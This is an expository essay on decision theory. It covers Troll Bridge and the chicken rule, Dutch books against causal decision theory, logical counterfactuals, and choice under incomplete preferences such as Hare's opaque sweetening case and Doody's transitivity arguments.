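In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents a problem that defeats the chicken rule, and credits all the results to Sam Eisenstat. A program can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. The program reasons in Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for whole numbers. A troll will blow up the bridge if the program crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

| | Arithmetic is consistent | Arithmetic is inconsistent |
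|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Take the stream | 0 | 0 |

Hardly anyone doubts that arithmetic is consistent, so the program could simply cross and collect 10. But suppose it chooses the option with the best value it can prove. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10, and that I cross anyway.
2. I can prove that the stream yields 0, so I would cross only if I had also proved some better result for crossing.
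3. Arithmetic then proves two different results for something I actually do, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.

So if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. Löb's theorem implies that there is such a proof, so the program takes the stream.

To Demski, the program seems wrong to be certain of an explosion when it ought to be unsure. He doesn't object to its choice not to cross, because a program that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own system is consistent, and so could never have established that the bridge was safe. One commenter thought the reasoning sane, because a program that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and hence that it is consistent, which would make it inconsistent. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before calling it insane.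 Otherwise the player might avoid a good move only because making it would be a sign of madness, when it would be a sign of madness only because the player avoids it.

The choice is harder to justify in a program that can weigh risks. Suppose the program follows a probabilistic chicken rule, under which it crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of zero, takes the stream if it assigns taking the stream a probability of zero, and otherwise picks the option with the higher expected utility, with ties going to the stream. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the program crosses because of the first clause. If the program could prove that crossing yields −10, the expected utility of crossing would be −10, so only the first clause could make it cross, and crossing would yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the program can again prove that crossing yields −10.

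If the program put the chance of an explosion at 1%, the expected value of crossing would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. It does not do this calculation because it is certain of the explosion. Demski notes that it would stay off the bridge even if being blown up reduced its payoff by only 0.000001.

Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. Demski describes a learning program that may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. A simple reinforcement learner can do better because it learns from rewards and proves nothing about itself. If it starts out optimistic about the bridge, it crosses and keeps crossing.

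Demski considers Troll Bridge a better version of the smoking lesion problem. Crossing is a sign of an internal fault, as smoking is a sign of the gene, and the agent avoids the act even though it does not cause the fault or the gene. The program reasons much as EDT does, by adding the act to what it knows and working out what follows.

The chicken rule keeps programs from acting on spurious proofs, but programs that use it can fail on Troll Bridge. Another idea was to trust a proof about what an option yields if it is short compared with any proof that the program won't take the option. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses the structure of Troll Bridge to argue against this idea, the purpose for which the problem was originally devised. Leong's forgetting is not obviously suited to Troll Bridge either, because Leong designed the method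 mainly for problems in which only a program's actual or predicted outputs matter, and the troll's response depends on why the program crosses.

### Betting against your own counterfactuals

Troll Bridge is a reason not to predict an option's consequences by conditioning on taking it. Yet Demski has also argued that if an agent's counterfactual predictions differ from its conditional ones, a bookmaker can exploit the difference. This is a Dutch book argument, in which the agent willingly accepts a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey and reports considerable debate about whether it can be made cogent.

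Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* uses the example of Death in Damascus. Suppose Death always predicts correctly where the agent will be, and the agent, which follows CDT, is equally likely to stay or run. While choosing, the agent gives itself a 50% chance of escaping. It will therefore pay a bookmaker 1 for a bet that returns 3 if it survives, since 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Once it has acted, it treats the act as evidence of where Death is and expects to die. The bookmaker then offers it 0.5 to promise to pay 3 if it survives, and it accepts. The two payments of 3 would cancel out, so the agent loses 0.5 whether it lives or dies.

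The agent can foresee this. But the second deal will be offered whether or not the agent takes the first bet, so the first bet still looks worth 0.5 while the agent is choosing. An EDT agent would refuse the first bet because it would expect to lose the 1.

The argument applies only to options that the agent gives some chance of taking, and the amount the bookmaker can extract shrinks as that chance does. It also assumes that the bets don't affect the original choice. A commenter challenged this assumption with the cosmic ray example. To exploit the agent's beliefs about the right path, the bookmaker has to get the agent to go right. But a bet that makes going right attractive also makes it an ordinary choice, so it is no longer a sign of damage.

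Demski answered with much smaller bets. Suppose a ray strikes on one occasion in a million, and the agent goes right without a ray on only one in a billion. Before choosing, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a bet that returns 2 units if it goes right and a ray strikes. The bet is worth about two millionths of a unit. While choosing to go left, the agent sells the bet back for a tenth of a millionth, because the bet pays nothing if it goes left. It loses nine tenths of a millionth either way.

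A causal decision theorist has a good reply to this version. An option should include only what the agent controls, so the agent can only choose to try to go left. A ray might still send it right, so the bet is still worth about two millionths, and the agent has no reason to sell it for less.

Death in Damascus is harder to deal with. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* discusses a similar argument by Ahmed. You can press a button, which costs you $1 if a reliable predictor expected you to press it and pays you $1 otherwise. Afterwards you may bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't.

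| | Predicted to press | Predicted not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −1 | 1 |
| Don't press, then bet | −1.50 | 0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | 0 | 0 |

You will want to bet, because you trust the predictor. If you also think the predictor probably expected you to press, CDT seems to recommend pressing, which guarantees a loss of 50 cents. Schwarz answers that your credence about the prediction should change as you deliberate. There is a stable state in which you decide not to press, become confident that the predictor foresaw this, and expect to win 50 cents. He thinks CDT should tell you to settle on the best stable state. He grants that versions of CDT that allow any stable state may permit the loss, though he doubts that pressing is stable.

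This answer requires a better state for the agent to settle on, which Death in Damascus lacks because the two cities are equally good. A causalist can still use another of Schwarz's distinctions. Perhaps the predictor can foresee decisions but not what an undecided agent will end up doing. An agent undecided between the cities would then still give itself a 50% chance of survival after acting, and would turn down Demski's second deal. If Death can also foresee what an undecided agent will do, the agent still takes the loss.

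Oesterheld and Conitzer get a similar result without any side bets. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box must be full, so a follower of CDT must give at least one box a probability of 0.5 or more of being full, which makes buying it worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Yet buyers lose 25 cents on average, because the box they choose is full only a quarter of the time. If the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents, a follower of CDT who foresees buying a box will pay. That is a certain loss of 20 cents, when declining both offers would have cost nothing.

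Some causalists reply that an ideal agent would be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this doesn't help a deterministic program whose code the seller has read. They see more promise in a version of CDT that uses several probability distributions and judges each option by the one under which it does worst. This version refuses to buy either box, because each is probably empty under one of the distributions, and it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. However, it is much more cautious than the theory causalists usually defend.

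Demski does not conclude that everyone should follow EDT, which fails at Troll Bridge. Instead, Demski suggests that the conditional and counterfactual expectations should in fact agree, without the agent computing one from the other. Suppose both expectations for crossing are 10. A proof that crossing yields −10 would lower the program's conditional expectation, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10, and the program could then cross for a good reason. The troll argument would fail because it requires crossing to be a sign of inconsistency. This leaves unexplained why the two expectations would agree in ordinary cases if nothing forces them to.

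### What a theory would have to supply

To compare the two bills, the program needs a way to suppose "my code outputs 10" that makes sense even if its code outputs 5. Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual. It must not imply everything, as a false "if" clause does in ordinary logic. It has to keep the universe's code, so that outputting 10 returns 10, and drop some fact about the program. A theory of logical counterfactuals must specify which fact to drop, and whether copies of the program elsewhere change their outputs too. If the program does output 10, the supposition should change nothing.

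Sjölander calls this last condition consistency, and his causal models satisfy it. They represent a supposition as a Pearl-style intervention, which works well here. If we delete the equation that determines the program's output and set the output to 10, the universe returns 10. Setting the other program to cross the bridge doesn't change whether arithmetic is consistent, so with a 1% chance of inconsistency, crossing is worth 9.8. But someone has to draw the model first, and arithmetic doesn't specify any causal arrows. If two copies of a program run, whoever draws the model has to decide whether they share one equation or have one each, which is much of what we wanted the theory to determine.

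*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) belongs to a wider philosophical debate about counterpossibles, conditionals whose "if" clause could not be true. On one traditional view, all counterpossibles are true. It would then be true both that the program would get $10 if it output 10 and that it would get nothing, so it could not compare its options. The main alternative adds impossible worlds, and then needs an account of which ones are close.

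Other recent work changes the agent instead. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe, so what they learn about themselves also informs their predictions of similar agents. This suits a world containing copies of the agent, but the agent still can't condition on an action it is certain it won't take. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working agent for small Newcomb-like problems, in which rewards can depend on the agent's policy. The agent uses sets of probability distributions and plans for the worst case, much like the cautious version of CDT. It avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem because it does not search for proofs about its own code, but a program that does reason about its code would still need to know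 what to suppose when it considers an action.

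## Prizes that cannot be ranked against each other

The program that could not safely reason about taking the other bill still had prizes that were easy to rank, because $10 is more than $5. But even when it is clear which world goes with each option, and the worlds differ only in what your choice affects, you may be unable to say which outcome is better, as with the lives of the monk and the libertine. If you know which option leads to which outcome, it seems fine to take either, but it is harder to say what to do when you don't know.

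### A dollar that doesn't break the tie

Being unable to rank two things is different from finding them equally good. Schoenfield (2014) illustrates the difference in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* with an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Four quarters are worth exactly as much as a dollar bill, so adding a penny to either makes it worth more than the other. A cup of tea may taste neither better nor worse than a cup of coffee, but a little sugar can improve the tea without making it taste better than the coffee.

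This is the small-improvement test. A+ is A with an extra dollar. A and B are incomparable for you if you prefer neither to the other, and you prefer A+ to A but not to B. Incomparability here concerns value, not closeness to the actual world. Chang thinks things like the tea and the coffee stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity.

The test also applies to grave choices. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield imagine that you can save your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, but not both. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims. You would rather have the counselling than not, but it doesn't help you decide whom to save.

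Neither EDT nor CDT can be applied to someone with such preferences, because their formulas require a utility for every outcome. If A and B had different utilities, you would prefer one of them. If they had the same utility, A+ would have a higher one than B, and you would prefer A+. According to standard decision theory, it is irrational to have gaps in your preferences. Bales and colleagues reply that finite minds can't be required to keep a coherent ranking of infinitely many possible outcomes.

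### Two closed boxes

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) turned these gaps into a puzzle about uncertainty. Suppose you can't rank a skiing holiday (A) against a beach holiday (B), even if one of them comes with a dollar. A fair coin determines which of two closed boxes contains A and which contains B. You don't see where the prizes go, but you do see someone add a dollar to the right-hand box. You may take one box.

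| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A+ | B+ |
| Take the left box | B | A |

You are obviously permitted to take the right box, but the puzzle is whether you are required to. Your choice neither affects the coin nor gives evidence about it, so the dispute between EDT and CDT doesn't matter here.

One argument for taking the dollar uses the options' prospects, which are their possible outcomes with the probabilities of each. The right box gives you an even chance of A+ or B+, and the left box an even chance of A or B. In another game, a coin flip determines whether a single closed box contains A or B, and you may take the box with or without an extra dollar. You clearly must take the dollar in that game, and its two options have the same prospects as the right and left boxes. If prospects alone determine what you may choose, you must take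 the right box too.

Hare also argues that the dollar is a reason to take the right box, while anything you can say in favor of the left box, such as that it may contain the skiing holiday, is equally true of the right one.

The theory that Hare cautiously favours, prospectism, makes this precise. A completion of your preferences is a complete ranking that keeps every preference you have and fills in the gaps. You may choose an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one completion. For any completion, with utilities u,

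U(right) − U(left) = ½ × [u(A+) − u(A)] + ½ × [u(B+) − u(B)]

Both differences are positive, because you prefer an extra dollar on every completion. Suppose that on one completion A is worth 100, B is worth 70 and the dollar is worth 1. The right box is then worth 86 and the left box 85. If we swap the values of A and B, the totals stay the same. The left box is not the better choice on any completion, so you are not permitted to take it.

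In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), Bader reaches the same verdict without using utilities. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it gives you at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. Both boxes give you a one-half chance of something at least as good as A. But the chance of something at least as good as A+ is one half with the right box and zero with the left. The same holds for B and B+, so the right box stochastically dominates the left.

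This way of comparing options is hard to fault when only money is at stake. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe a gamble that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first pays less on tails, but it gives the same chances of larger prizes, and almost everyone would take it.

### If you could look inside

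The opposing argument is that you already know the right box contains nothing you prefer to what is in the left, because this is true in each possible world. If A is in the right box, taking that box gets you A+ and taking the left would get you B, and you don't prefer A+ to B. If B is in the right box, taking that box gets you B+ and taking the left would get you A, and you don't prefer B+ to A. Hare grants that this argument is powerful. If you could look inside, you would think it permissible to take either box, and it seems reasonable to defer to your better-informed self.

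Bales and colleagues turn this idea into a principle they call Competitiveness, which says that you may choose an option if, in every world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. The principle permits taking either box, because there is no world in which one box gives you something worse than the other. In the game with one box, however, refusing the dollar always gets you something worse, either A instead of A+ or B instead of B+. The principle can therefore treat the two games differently, although their prospects are the same.

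The rule also permits forgoing much larger sums. If it would take $1,000 to make you prefer one holiday to the other, the rule lets you leave $999 in the right box. Someone who finds it harmless to forgo a dollar may be less comfortable forgoing $999.

Bales and colleagues object to counting the dollar as a separate reason. In their example, your house has burnt down, and a charity offers you a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. You can't rank the two vouchers. A coin decides which box holds which voucher. The charity adds a dollar to the right box, and if the coin landed heads, it also adds a suit to each box.

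| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | suit-shop voucher, suit, $1 | casual voucher, $1 |
| Left box | casual voucher, suit | suit-shop voucher |

A suit together with casual clothes is far better than anything else you could get, so you should take the left box. Comparing the reasons item by item wrongly favors the right box, because both boxes give you an even chance of each voucher and of the suit, but only the right box has a dollar.

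This is a good objection to the argument from reasons, but it does not affect the calculation with completions, because that calculation uses whole outcomes. If every completion makes the suit with casual clothes much better than the rest, every completion favours the left box.

Bales and colleagues also object that prospectism's verdict depends on the coin being fair. Suppose a die puts A in the right box with probability 1/6 and B with probability 5/6. On the completion that values A at 100, B at 70 and the dollar at 1, the right box is worth 76, including the dollar, and the left 95. If we swap the values of A and B, the right box is worth 96 and the left 75, so prospectism permits either box. In the game with one box, you must take the dollar whatever the odds, so they doubt that our judgement about that game supports prospectism.

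A prospectist can answer that the die gives you something to say for the left box, namely a better chance of the skiing holiday. Still, the margin is thin. If p is the chance that A is in the right box, a and b are the utilities of A and B, and the dollar is worth 1, then

U(right) − U(left) = 1 + (2p − 1)(a − b)

If completions can put A and B almost $1,000 apart in either direction, you are required to take the right box only when p is between about 49.95% and 50.05%.

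### What is expected value for?

Schoenfield gives a deeper reason for permitting either choice. In her example, you want to give money to a meals programme or a school arts programme, and the two gifts would be on a par. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but you have forgotten which is which. If you go east, you could also give a lift to a traveller with a heavy suitcase. Every completion favours going east, for the same reason that every completion favours the right box, but Schoenfield thinks it is permissible to go west.

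She argues that we care about expected value only because we care about value. If you are certain that neither option will bring about more value than the other, she thinks a theory that still requires you to choose one of them has an "expected-value fetish". She compares such a theory to a doctor who recommends spinach over kale for your health when everyone knows that neither would make you healthier than the other.

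She can also explain why going east seems right. We usually can't rule out that the two gifts are equally good, and if they are, the lift makes east better. The lift stops mattering only if you are sure that the gifts are on a par. Saying that the ranking of the gifts is merely indeterminate does not avoid the problem, because it would then be determinately true that you ought to go east, even though you are certain that neither result is determinately better.

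Schoenfield's principle, LINK, also requires you to choose one option over another if you are certain it will bring about more value. She says that traditional expected value theory satisfies LINK. Ryan Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* points out that evidential decision theory doesn't, since it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem although two-boxing is certain to pay more. So LINK belongs to a view of rational choice that causal decision theorists share, but a prospectist may hold a different one. On Hare's view, rationality means doing what you have most reason to do. If someone later asked why you took the left box, you could not name any feature you care about that it was more likely to have than the right box.

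Francis and Gustafsson question the appeal to your better-informed self. Suppose you will get A however a coin lands, and you can choose whether to get an extra dollar on heads or on tails. You should be indifferent between these options now, even though you know you won't be once you learn how the coin landed. You can't adopt every attitude that you know you would have with full information, so defenders of the left box must explain why you can adopt a lack of preference.

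They agree with Schoenfield that outcomes are what matter, but they think we should look at what makes outcomes good. Suppose you can't rank a career as a lawyer, which pays $50,000 a year more, against one as a poet, which is more fulfilling. A coin toss has decided which career is in the left box and which is in the right, and the right box adds a dollar to the salary. If the right box contains the poet's career, it pays $49,999 less than the left, and if it contains the lawyer's, it pays $50,001 more. The differences in fulfilment cancel out, but the differences in pay leave the right box ahead. They call it an "overall-ranking fetish" to ignore this because neither career is better overall.

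In another of their examples, you can take a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, or a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. You may be unable to rank the first package against either of the others. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse than the first package in both respects. If you value money and holidays linearly, you would presumably refuse the gamble, but a rule that compares outcomes world by world permits it.

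### Two buttons and a failure of transitivity

In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody isolates the disagreement by adding a third option, the right box without its dollar. This option has the same prospect as the left box, so if only prospects matter, you should be indifferent between the two. You should prefer the right box with its dollar to the right box without it, because the dollar makes it better in both worlds. It follows that you should prefer the right box with its dollar to the left box, assuming that when you are indifferent between two options, anything you prefer to one you also prefer to the other.

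A defender of the left box can reject the first step of this argument, that options with the same prospect are equally good. In each world, the left box and the right box without its dollar contain prizes you can't rank. On this view, that makes the two options incomparable, even though they share a prospect. The dispute is about whether it matters which outcome occurs in which world, once the outcomes and their chances are fixed.

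However, another of Doody's arguments compares outcomes only within a world. You have two buttons. If you press button A, you win prize A on heads, and if you don't, you win prize A on tails. If you press button B, you win prize B on tails, and if you don't, you win prize B on heads.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | A | B |
| Press only button A | A and B | nothing |
| Press neither | B | A |

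Compared with pressing both buttons, pressing only button A gets you an extra B on heads and loses you B on tails. Heads and tails are equally likely, so you should be indifferent between these options. Compared with pressing neither, pressing only button A gets you an extra A on heads and loses you A on tails, so you should be indifferent there too. If indifference is transitive, you should be indifferent between pressing both buttons and pressing neither. With a dollar added to pressing both, this becomes the choice between the right box and the left.

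The argument assumes that having one holiday doesn't change how much you value the other. Francis and Gustafsson avoid this assumption by using a third outcome that is worse than both prizes. Consider four gambles on three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | apple | orange | poison |
| Gamble 2 | poison | orange | apple |
| Gamble 3 | orange | poison | apple |
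| Gamble 4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the one before by swapping the poison with a fruit, and it shouldn't matter to you which of two equally likely states has the fruit and which has the poison. So you should be indifferent between the first gamble and the last. Both give you poison in state 3, so by the sure thing principle you can ignore that state. You should then be indifferent about which of the other two states has the apple and which has the orange, even if you can't rank apples against oranges.

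Someone who compares outcomes world by world can resist both arguments only by giving up transitivity, which means accepting each step but rejecting the conclusion, or by giving up something that seems as secure, such as the sure thing principle. Doody (2019) argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory for incomplete preferences violates transitivity if it never requires you to prefer an option to one that does no worse in every world.

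Matters are worse for a stronger rule that requires you to prefer an option if it is never worse and sometimes better. Francis and Gustafsson apply it to three more gambles, again with equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble Y | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble Z | B | A | A+ |

X is better than Y in state 1 and unranked against it in the other two states, so you must prefer X to Y. Similarly, Y is better than Z in state 2 and Z is better than X in state 3, and each pair is unranked in the other two states. You must therefore also prefer Y to Z and Z to X, which makes a cycle. All three gambles have the same prospect, so a prospectist is indifferent between them.

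Incomplete preferences alone expose you to losses. Bales and colleagues describe someone who swaps A for B, pays ten cents to exchange B for B+, swaps B+ for A, and starts again, losing ten cents each time. Doody considers cyclic preferences more serious because they require you to make every trade, whereas incomplete preferences let you refuse swaps between options you can't rank. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, argues that someone with incomplete preferences can still choose rationally over a series of decisions.

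### Paying to avoid a die roll

Prospectism has a problem case of its own, which Doody considers more damaging than the original box case. Suppose the right box has an extra $20 in it instead of an extra $1, and you still can't rank the holidays. You can pay $2.50 for the right box or let a die decide for free. If the die lands on 1, you get the left box. Otherwise, you get the right box.

| | A on the right, die lands on 1 | A on the right, 2 to 6 | B on the right, die lands on 1 | B on the right, 2 to 6 |
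|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | B + $17.50 |
| Roll | B | A + $20 | A | B + $20 |

Rolling never gives you a worse outcome than paying would, and five times in six it gives you a better one. But on every completion, paying adds $17.50 to the average value of the holidays, while rolling adds only 5/6 × $20, or about $16.67. If you value money linearly, prospectism therefore requires you to pay.

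The argument from reasons no longer helps the prospectist, because there are good reasons to roll. You will probably end up with something you prefer, and you certainly won't end up with anything worse. Doody objects that prospectism gives these facts no weight. A prospectist can reply that these facts leave out what happens if the die lands on 1, when you get a different holiday and $17.50 less. The changes of holiday balance out between the two ways the coin could land, but the loss of money doesn't. On average, you lose about $2.92 this way and gain about $2.08 from the other rolls.

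That reply relies on the comparison across worlds that the other side rejects. But Doody uses two more options to show that rejecting it has an unwelcome consequence here too. By the argument about the buttons, you should prefer paying to having the left box with $17. You should prefer the left box with $17 to the left box with a five-sixths chance of $20.25, because that chance is worth less than $17. And you should prefer the left box with that chance to rolling, which gives you the same chances of the holidays but only $20 when you win. If preference is transitive, you should therefore prefer paying to rolling.

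One could try to require the dollar in Hare's case and still permit rolling. Doody describes a theory that allows an option whenever it is no worse in any world and you have some reason to take it. Suppose you can add either a dollar or a lottery ticket with a tiny chance of winning a million to the left box, and you would rather have the dollar. With the dollar, the left box still never beats a right box that contains $20, so you must prefer the right. The ticket might make the left box better than the right, so the left becomes permissible, even though the ticket is the less attractive addition.
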